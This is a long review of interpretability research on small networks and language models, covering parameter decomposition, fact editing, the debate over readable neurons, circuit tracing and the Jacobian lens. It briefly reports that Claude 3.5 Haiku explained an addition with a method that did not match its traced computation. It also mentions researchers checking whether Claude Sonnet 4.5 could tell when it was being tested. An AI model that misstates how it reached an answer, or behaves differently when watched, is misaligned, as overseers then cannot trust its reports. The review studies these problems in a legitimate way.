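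Many of their networks seemed to use neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that had learned the task arranged the numbers in circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged them in lines or more complicated curves. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes the circle as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. The percentages may be low partly because Zhong and colleagues counted an arrangement as a circle only if it scored at least 99.5% on their measure.

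McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that the clock and the pizza are versions of one more general method. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 (3, 10, 17 and so on), but only 10 also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. In the network, neurons of one frequency narrow the answer down to numbers that are close together on that frequency's circle, and combining a few frequencies leaves only one candidate.

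In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) reanalysed a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. When they looked at all the neurons of one frequency together, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs in both networks. The points filled a disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts. The two designs also gave nearly identical results across hundreds of newly trained networks. They concluded that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

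The original ablations didn't reveal this because Nanda and colleagues replaced the neurons' outputs with formulas, which tests what the neurons pass on but not how they calculate it. The clock and the pizza both pass on something close to the cosine of *x* + *y*. So the beginning and end of the original account, in which the network turns numbers into angles and compares each answer with their sum, have held up much better than the middle. Those parts may be enough for a reviewer who wants to know whether the network really adds, but predicting which sums it is most likely to get wrong also requires understanding the middle step, because the pizza is weakest when the inputs' angles are nearly opposite.

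### Two explanations of the same permutation networks

Another dispute concerned networks that combine two rearrangements of five items, such as the cups in the earlier example. Given two of the 120 possible rearrangements, the network has to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing the first and then the second.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) explained these networks using representation theory, a branch of mathematics that assigns a matrix to each rearrangement so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. The clock is a simple case in which the matrices are rotations. On their account, the network looks up the two matrices, multiplies them and finds the answer whose matrix best fits the product.

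Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from a simple case with single numbers. They explained the networks by cosets, which here are sets of rearrangements that have something in common, such as moving the cup in place 5 to place 1. Suppose the first rearrangement moves the cup in place 5 to place *i*, and the second moves whichever cup is in place *j* to place 1. The cup from place 5 ends up in place 1 only if *i* = *j*. Two neurons can check this:

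$$\text{ReLU}(2i-2j) + \text{ReLU}(2j-2i) = 2\,|i-j|$$

The total is zero only when *i* and *j* are equal. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pair of starting and finishing places, are enough to identify any rearrangement of five cups.

Stander and colleagues had good evidence for this. In 126 of 128 networks, removing every neuron that didn't fit the coset pattern left the accuracy unchanged. They also predicted the effects of several changes. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution to the neurons reduced the accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%. When they replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which lets one neuron replace the pair described above, the loss fell by a factor of several million. They argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication was equally consistent with the use of cosets.

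Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described the individual neurons correctly but hadn't fully explained how the neurons work together. In their account, each rearrangement shuffles a fixed set of vectors, and each neuron handles one pair of vectors from the set. This implies both the matrix patterns and the coset patterns. It also explains why networks in Chughtai and colleagues' results learned one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another. The common kind needs 25 neurons, one for each pair from a set of five vectors, while the rare kind needs 100.

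They tested each account by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for a network, as Gross and colleagues had done for networks that pick the largest number. The coset account guaranteed no accuracy above 0% for any of the 100 networks they trained. Their own account guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks, and checking it took about a third of the time needed to try every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, and in many of these they found specific ways the weights departed from their account.

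Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset method, and got results in the same direction. An explanation can therefore pass several causal tests because it is partly right, or because another explanation makes the same predictions. A successful proof is much stronger evidence, but a failed one may mean either that the explanation is wrong or that the researchers were too cautious in turning it into a proof. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been too cautious with the coset account.

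### Reading logical rules from weights

In these disputes, researchers had to discover the network's method before they could check it. Another approach is to build a network so that its rules are easy to extract. Cingillioglu (2022), in *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Logic-based Inference*, did this with "semi-symbolic" layers, which learn to act like the logical operations "and" and "or". After training, Cingillioglu removed unnecessary weights and rounded the others to fixed values. This produced an exact set of logical rules that an ordinary logic program could run and check.

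That is close to what doctors got from MYCIN, except that the network learned both the rules and the properties they refer to from images. A rule such as "if an object has property 3 and property 7, answer yes" has a clear logical form, but a reviewer can't judge it without finding out what the two properties are.

Ordinary networks can also learn logical rules that researchers can read from the weights. In Red Hat's *Cracking the code*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained a network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons on a formula that is "true" when both inputs in any of eight pairs are on. The raw weights looked meaningless. After the researchers placed paired inputs side by side and kept only the neurons that push the output towards "true", the two columns of weights in every pair were almost identical.

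The network had spread each rule over several neurons. Inputs 3 and 11, for example, form a pair that uses six neurons, one of which also serves three other pairs. All six are active when inputs 3 and 11 are on, but only two are active when inputs 3 and 4, which are not a pair, are on, so sharing neurons does little harm. Other neurons push the output towards "false" in such cases.

Adler and colleagues knew the formula and used it to sort the columns. Someone who didn't know it could compare all 120 pairs of columns, which is easy with 16 inputs. It would be much harder in a network whose inputs have no fixed meaning and whose rules nobody has written down.

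### Transformers with most of their weights set to zero

OpenAI researchers have tried to make language models easier to read by limiting their connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do the task with every other part of the model frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well.

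One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. Removing the circuits found for these tasks severely damaged performance, even with the rest of the model intact. The quotation mark circuit passes all four tests, since "the opening mark was double" is a readable step that can be true or false.

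A circuit for closing lists was more revealing because one of its steps was wrong. The correct choice between one closing bracket and two depends on whether the list is inside another list. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, instead of counting them, and checks whether the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues saw that a long list would dilute the average, and correctly predicted that the model would then close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Here, people read a step, judged it unreliable and used it to predict errors in the complete model, as a reviewer would hope to do.

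Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. For a given size, sparser models were easier to read but worse at predicting code. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models. More complicated tasks also produced less tidy circuits, with some concepts still spread over several parts.

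Researchers can find a simple circuit for one task without learning what its weights do in the rest of the model's work. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, looked for a short description of when a single weight matters in any text. They set the weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write rules to identify those places. The best rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it only where the rule didn't apply recovered at most 25%.

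| Model | Non-zero weights with a description that held up reliably across ten new samples of text |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but only about 15% of the non-zero weights sampled from Gao and colleagues' model had a description that passed reliably. On the text used to write the descriptions, 37% of the weights had one that passed, and on a single new sample of text, 35% did. Most of the drop to 15% came from requiring reliable results across ten samples. A description such as "matters after verbs of speaking" also shows only when a weight has an effect, not what it contributes to the calculation.

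### From small networks to large ones

These experiments show that ordinary training can produce separate, causally effective steps that people can read, even when the knowledge is distributed. They give much less evidence of how often this happens in large language models. The researchers chose tasks with exact answers, and for modular addition they could list every input. They also knew which mathematics to look for. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and a researcher spent about a day on each. They accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

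The disputes about small networks apply to large models more directly than the successes do. Competent teams reached different conclusions about one-layer networks, even though they could test every input and had the relevant mathematics. An explanation of a much larger model based on a few successful interventions deserves at least as much caution.

To connect a sparse model to an existing small dense one, Gao and colleagues trained the sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. They changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the signal for a single one, then translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the dense model has a usable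 signal for the type of quotation mark, but it could process that signal through different steps than the sparse model does.

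## Experiments on the weights of language models

Developers train most language models to predict text, not to have readable weights, so researchers have to look for separate parts in the weights after training. The two-fact matrix showed why this is hard, since it can be split into two parts in endless ways and the split that matters can be identified only from the inputs. Parameter decomposition chooses the split using a model's behaviour on real text. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) was the first paper to apply this method to a complete language model. Four of its eight authors work at Goodfire, a startup that studies the insides of neural networks.

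### Splitting a weight matrix into pieces

The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces and a remainder:

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta$$

Here *U* and *V* are lists of numbers. The more the incoming activations point along a piece's *V*, the larger the multiple of its *U* that the piece adds to the output. A piece of this form is called a rank-one matrix. For example, the Paris half of the two-fact matrix responds to the pattern for Paris and adds the pattern for France. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows the method to handle features in superposition.

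Countless sums of this kind fit any matrix, so Bushnaq and colleagues train the pieces to meet four requirements:

- The pieces and the remainder add up to the original weights, and the remainder is small.
- The model needs as few pieces as possible on any one input.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.
- Removing the pieces that the model doesn't need on an input, in any combination, leaves its output the same.

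A second network estimates which pieces the model needs. At each token, it gives every piece an importance *g* between 0 and 1. The researchers then multiply each piece by a number *m* and run the model with the altered weights:

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\,U_c V_c^\top + m_\Delta\,\Delta, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1, \quad 0 \le m_\Delta \le 1$$

A piece with an importance of 1 must stay unchanged, but one with an importance of 0 can be multiplied by any number from 0 to 1, and the model should still give almost the same probabilities for the next token. The remainder always has an importance of 0, so it can't contain anything the model needs.

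Making every piece rank-one keeps it fairly simple, but one piece could still do two unrelated jobs on different texts. For example, if two rank-one matrices write in the same direction, their sum is also rank-one. The training therefore penalizes pieces that are needed often, which favors putting unrelated jobs in separate pieces.

### What the adversarial test adds

Suppose one piece raises the score of the word "her" by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that always removes every supposedly unneeded piece together would wrongly count them as unneeded. Under the fourth requirement, both pieces count as needed, because removing only one changes the score by 5.

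This requirement also rules out a way of cheating. Someone could invent a separate piece for each text in the training data, design it to reproduce the model's output on that text, and label it the only important piece there. These pieces would match the model on all of those texts without showing how it works. The match would fail once researchers left some of the other pieces switched on, because those pieces would interfere with the output.

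Twenty unneeded pieces, each either kept or removed, allow more than a million combinations. A language model has thousands of pieces, so nobody can try every combination. An earlier version of the method tried combinations at random, which can miss the few that damage the output. Bushnaq and colleagues added an adversarial test, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the multipliers in whatever direction damages the output most.

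If a decomposition passes, explanations of single answers can be combined. The pieces needed for one sentence, together with the pieces needed for another, should still handle both. An explanation that works only when all the other pieces are turned off doesn't have this property.

### The pieces of a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a model with four layers and 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They found 9,972 active pieces in its 24 main weight matrices, and the model needed about 205 of them at each token. Running only the pieces with some importance raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the important pieces reproduce a noticeably weaker model.

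The decomposition also only partly passed the adversarial test. After 20 rounds of adjustment, the KL divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original's was 0.83, where 0 means identical. After 320 rounds, it was 40. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete resistance would be desirable, because the program can add up traces of random interference from many idle pieces until they matter. They don't know how much resistance is enough. For now, calling a piece "unneeded" means that a limited search found no serious harm in removing it.

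To measure how readable the pieces were, the researchers gave a language model several passages on which a piece was important and one on which it wasn't, and asked the model to find the odd one out. The pieces scored about as well as the units of transcoders, which are wider networks trained to imitate a model's MLPs with only a few units active at a time. That result ignores importance values below 0.1, and the scores were much lower without this cut-off. The pieces also reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did for the same number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both methods towards the same goal.

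The methods differed more clearly when the researchers allowed each one more parts. Transcoders used almost all the extra units, often by splitting a broad feature into narrower ones. In the other method, the number of active pieces hardly changed as the limit went from half to four times its original value. This is some evidence that the pieces belong to the model, since their number depended little on the limit the researchers chose.

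The pieces themselves can differ between runs even when their number is stable. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) compares two decompositions of this model that started from different random numbers. The best matches averaged about 0.5 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and unrelated directions score near 0. Anyone citing a particular piece as a step in the model's reasoning would have to check that it appears again when the decomposition is repeated.

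### Attention spread over several heads

Each attention layer of a transformer has several heads, which run in parallel and can each use information from different earlier tokens. Researchers have usually studied heads one at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues found that most attention pieces had weights in several heads.

Two pieces in the second layer, for example, work together to direct the model's attention to the most recent tokens. When the researchers removed one of these pieces, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Another pair, which works mainly in a single head, directs attention from a verb such as "is" back to an earlier "it". This pair sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence, and a person who reads that step can see that it is wrong.

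### Six pieces or 150

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the parts of the model's weights behind this prediction. When they switched off everything else, six parts were enough to give "her" a probability of 0.895. Four of them carry information from "princess" to the next position, indicating that the subject is female. The other two detect that "lost" is a verb and make a pronoun more likely. The same six parts also worked for "The lady lost".

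This explanation is short, readable and partly right. Removing one of the six pieces from the complete model changed the model's first choice to "his". But the six failed the adversarial test completely, with the probability of "her" falling below 0.0005. Some of the pieces they leave out push towards other words, and some counteract that push. When the researchers included the adversarial test in the search, they needed 150 pieces, and the test could still lower the probability of "her" to 0.443. They didn't try to explain all 150.

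The six pieces give a good explanation of why the model preferred "her" to "his", but they aren't enough to check for a forbidden reason, which requires a complete list of what the prediction depended on. For example, a six-piece explanation of a loan refusal could correctly cite the applicant's debts but omit a piece that carried the applicant's district.

The same search for "The prince lost his crown" also found six pieces, which were less specific to one gender. Running only those pieces on the sentence about the princess produced "his". The model therefore seems to default to male pronouns unless something signals a woman, an assumption that a reviewer could recognise and object to.

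In the other case study, about brackets, the model predicts ">" after "< u , v" with a probability of 0.547. The full explanation has 158 pieces. Removing two of them from the model lowered the probability to 0.046, and the model gave other closing marks a higher probability. It still had the information that a bracket was open, but not which kind. The researchers couldn't work out what one of the attention pieces did.

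This example also shows that a simpler test, running only the 158 pieces, can mislead. In the complete model, removing the attention pieces that write to the last position in the second layer cut the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. When the researchers ran only the 158 pieces and removed the same ones, the probability stayed close to 1, so anyone relying on that test alone would have concluded that this attention was irrelevant.

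Bushnaq and colleagues also note that their diagrams show how strongly one piece influenced another on a given input, but not which operation connected them. A reviewer can see that information about the open bracket reached a later piece, but can't redo that step the way they could redo the clerk's multiplication.

They finished by editing one piece of the model by hand. The piece responds to the start of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and they replaced its *U* with the direction for the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Ordinary training on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects, and the researchers say they picked an easy case. But the edit had the effect that their interpretation of the piece predicted, which is better evidence for that interpretation than its plausibility alone.

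### Chosen behaviours and larger models

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of computation. Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce it by decomposing only what the model uses on chosen inputs and leaving everything else in the remainder. They extracted the 1,638 pieces of the same four-layer model that process CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. This took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. A model made from those pieces alone behaved fairly similarly to the original on CSS but failed on other languages.

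Vigouroux and Sharkey then studied a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters, not counting those that represent tokens. Python programmers usually write "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", and the model had memorised both. They found pieces specific to each phrase and could erase either completion with almost no effect on other text. They also swapped what two pairs of pieces wrote without changing what they read, and the model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np".

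The swap is strong evidence that the model stored each association in a form that separates the cue from the response. The method hadn't trained the pieces to be swappable, and the researchers tried the swap only on the two pairs they had chosen in advance. However, Vigouroux and Sharkey describe the task as relatively easy and warn that a model may have backup mechanisms that their method misses.

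Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied a related method to Qwen-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. They tied each piece of a weight matrix to a feature in the model's activations, so that the piece is active only when the feature is present. They also trained the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output, so they didn't have to trace every change through all the later layers.

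On the odd-one-out test, where guessing scores 0.20, their pieces scored 0.57 and those from Bushnaq and colleagues' method scored 0.22. Removing the pieces most closely tied to a chosen feature was 6.7 times as well targeted as removing random pieces. But the researchers decomposed only one of the model's weight matrices. They also left out the requirement that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination, because including it had mixed or negative effects on their measures. So this is evidence that a model of this size contains readable pieces, but not that a reviewer could safely ignore the rest.

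The largest model that Cao and colleagues decomposed in full was GPT-2 small, from 2019. They recovered steps that earlier researchers had found it uses to name the recipient in a sentence. Some pieces were less specific than expected. For example, one responded to a word that follows any name, although the task seems to require detecting a word that follows a specific name, such as "John".

### Editing a single fact

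Researchers tried to change individual facts in the weights well before they could decompose a whole model. The best-known method is ROME, which Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). To find where a model recalls a fact, they first gave it a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle" so that the model lost the answer "Seattle". They then restored its original activations one at a time. Restoring the output of MLPs in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, was especially likely to bring the answer back.

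ROME then changes one matrix in one of those MLPs. Let *k* be the pattern that reaches the matrix when the subject is the Eiffel Tower, and let *v* be an output that leads the model to answer "Rome". The new matrix is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

where *C* summarises the patterns that usually reach the matrix, so that the change disturbs them as little as possible. Multiplying W′ by *k* gives exactly *v*. Applied to the two-fact matrix, this formula can move Paris to Italy and leave Rome where it is:

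$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Edited models often gave the new answer to reworded questions too, which suggested that ROME had changed the fact where the model stored it. Peter Hase and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They used the restoration test to measure how strongly each layer seemed to store a fact, and found almost no relation between that and how well an edit to the layer worked. Edits could succeed even in layers where the test showed little sign of the fact.

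Each layer adds its output to a running total, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what another contributes. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can control the answer, but another layer may have supplied the original answer. The numpy swap is better evidence about storage because it redirected existing pieces without changing their cues.

Edits also tend not to carry over to other facts that follow from the new one. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy. In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues built a set of about 5,000 edits to test such consequences and found that the editing methods of the time often failed. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

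A person who comes to believe that the tower has moved can use that belief as a premise in many different inferences. A fact in the prompt works somewhat like this, but an edit to the weights often works more like a changed answer to one set of related questions. The original fact wasn't necessarily isolated in the same way, since training may have connected it to other knowledge through weights that the edit didn't change.

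*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), by Wanli Yang and colleagues, tested edited models on ordinary question answering. Earlier tests had fed the model the correct answer word by word, which made success much easier. Without that help, edits succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with about 97% in earlier reports, and the methods failed badly after 1,000 edits in a row. Newer methods such as AlphaEdit confine each change to directions that a sample of other facts doesn't use. This protects those facts, but it doesn't update other answers that should change as a result of the edit.

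*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) helps explain why single facts are so hard to edit. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Because those neurons mostly stood for concepts related to the fact, they conclude that facts can be both distributed and readable. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" to the output both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. Much as Ramsey and colleagues would have expected, no neuron in the model is the belief about the Gospel, but a reader can still understand what this one contributes.

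### How much of a large model researchers understand

Shone and Dunlap's study appeared during a public argument about reading neurons. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had given up too early on reading them. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, had helped produce some of the original evidence that neurons mix unrelated things. He now thinks that he and others misread that evidence, and that superposition was the wrong explanation for the image model they had studied.

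According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an MIT Technology Review report on the dispute, one of Cammarata's examples is a neuron that responds to both cars and cats. He now interprets it as detecting a V shape that the two share. He also retrained the image model with newer design features, keeping the size and data the same. In the retrained model, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

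Cammarata gives preliminary figures for one language model, Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In a 2023 project that he started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable, even by the most generous measure. He says that many apparently unrelated jobs develop from one another during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to respond to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

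Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and accepts that the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one thing. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each forward pass raised the loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy.

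Some support comes from outside Goodfire. Months earlier, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explanations based on MLP neurons need no more parts than explanations based on features that a separately trained network extracts. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

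*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall outlook much.

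Cammarata reports that 90% of neurons have one main job, while Hilton says that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models. The figures differ because Cammarata is counting neurons whose activity people can describe, while Hilton is talking about how the whole system works. Studies of small networks show how much these can differ. In both the addition and the permutation networks, researchers described individual neurons accurately, but later work found that they had got part of the overall method wrong or left it unexplained.

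I find the evidence for readable neurons fairly good, but the evidence for readable reasoning much weaker. Telling a neuron's typical passages from random text is an easy test, because a description as loose as "about Colorado" would often be enough. A small rise in average loss could hide a large change in the few cases that a reviewer cares about. *Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata himself considers the role of combinations of neurons an open question. testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that it also isn't clear how far the results apply to the leading companies' models, because their designs are not public.

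### Changing aims at the laboratories

Two of the largest research teams in the field had meanwhile put more weight on goals that don't require a complete explanation. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that over the past year it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering, and that it would instead choose practical problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and judge its progress by experimental results. In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had set a target of reliably detecting most problems in a model by 2027. Later that year, before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company's researchers examined the model's activations for signs that it could tell when it was being tested.

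These goals are easier to reach because a detector can be useful even if nobody knows how the model arrives at its answers. For example, a lender could use one to flag decisions in which the model represented an applicant's ethnicity. But a flag wouldn't establish whether ethnicity caused a refusal, and an applicant who appealed would need to know that.

Work on the more ambitious aim continues. Shone and Dunlap did their study in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and Bushnaq and colleagues still hope to explain a whole network by combining explanations of single predictions. They would need to automate most of that work, since they traced only small parts of a few predictions by hand in a four-layer model.

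## Experiments on the internal activity of language models

A reviewer of a particular answer may learn more from the model's activations than from its weights. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method for following activations. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model.

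### Drawing a graph of one answer

The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a more readable stand-in for the model's MLPs made up of units called features. Unlike the transcoders in the weight experiments, it lets each feature add to the output of every later layer as well as its own. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Researchers label a feature by looking at passages that activate it, so one that responds to passages about Texas is labeled "Texas".

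When Ameisen and colleagues put their best stand-in into a small 18-layer model, the modified model's first choice for the next token matched the original's on only about half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, they therefore add an error term wherever the stand-in's output differs from the original's, and copy the attention patterns from the original run. With these corrections, the modified model's output on that prompt exactly matches the original's.

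They can then calculate how much an active feature *s* contributes to a later feature *t*:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here *a* is the activation of the earlier feature and *w* is the strength of its connection to the later one. Suppose two features with activations of 2 and 3 connect to a third with strengths of 0.5 and −0.2. They contribute 1 and −0.6, so the third receives 0.4 in total.

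An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions, with arrows leading from the words of the prompt through the features to the possible next tokens. It also includes the error terms as sources, though nobody can interpret them. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program deletes the least influential parts. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes, and the smaller graph explains 20% less of the behaviour. The researchers then group related features by hand.

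Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". Since the graph describes the stand-in, the researchers tested the graph by changing the original model's activations. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

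The model's intermediate step, Texas, is one that a person can read and check. But the graph also contained a path from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. A reviewer who finds a sensible step in such a graph can't assume that the answer depended only on that step.

### Adding 36 and 59

The model also used several parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One path estimated the total at roughly 92. Another worked out only the last digit, getting 5 from 6 and 9. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, so the two results together are enough to give the right answer.

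When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. That method is correct, but it does not match the computation the researchers had traced. The model could have learned to explain addition from textbooks and to do it from the many sums in its training text, and nothing in that training ensures that its explanation matches its calculation. A reviewer given only the explanation would check a carried 1 that may have played no part in the answer.

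Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even those examples capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The original graphs also showed what information attention moved between tokens, but not why. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added a way to explain the attention patterns. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, several groups have since rebuilt the method for open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

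*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a more specific problem with this kind of stand-in. In a toy model whose method was known, a cross-layer transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps. The outputs stayed the same, and the pressure to use few features encouraged the change. In the Dallas example, a stand-in with this fault might have a single feature leading straight from Dallas to Austin even if the model always goes through Texas. Because the fault hides steps and doesn't invent them, it gives more reason to doubt the shortcut and little reason to doubt the Texas step, which also survived a test in the original model.

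### Reading what a model is ready to say

Circuit tracing requires a large stand-in for the model and much labelling by hand. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced a less demanding method, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which turns the activations in a middle layer into a ranked list of words. Most of the paper's experiments were on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

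A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Suppose we raise one activation in layer ℓ very slightly and record how much every number in the final layer changes, both at the same token and at later ones. Repeating this for each activation fills in the table. Gurnee and colleagues average the tables over many token positions in a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

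To read the activations *h* at some point in that layer, they multiply them by the averaged table and then by *W*, the matrix that normally turns the final list into a score for every token:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\,h_\ell)\big)$$

The "norm" step rescales the list, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The lens skips the remaining layers and estimates which words these activations tend to make the model say, immediately or later. It averages over many texts because the same activations can have different effects in different contexts. A representation of a spider might lead the model to say "eight" after a question about legs, but across many contexts its most typical effect is to make the model more likely to say "spider".

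An older method, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's final output from each layer. Gurnee and colleagues found that it often misses the intermediate steps. On a question with Mars as the intermediate step and red as the answer, the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards, while the J-lens showed "Mars" first. So a method that predicts the answer better can reveal less about how the model reached it.

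The J-lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction in the activations. Because there are more tokens than dimensions, many different combinations of these directions add up to the same activations, much as the two-fact matrix could be split in endless ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few directions at a time, usually no more than 25, and no negative amounts. The J-space consists of everything such combinations can express. At any moment, it contains a small set of concepts that the model is ready to put into words, whether or not it is about to say them.

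The readings make little sense in the first third of the layers, and in the last few they mostly show the next token. The layers in between are more informative. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 was told to copy out a sentence about a painting and work out 3² − 2 at the same time. As it copied, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", though neither number appeared in what the model wrote.

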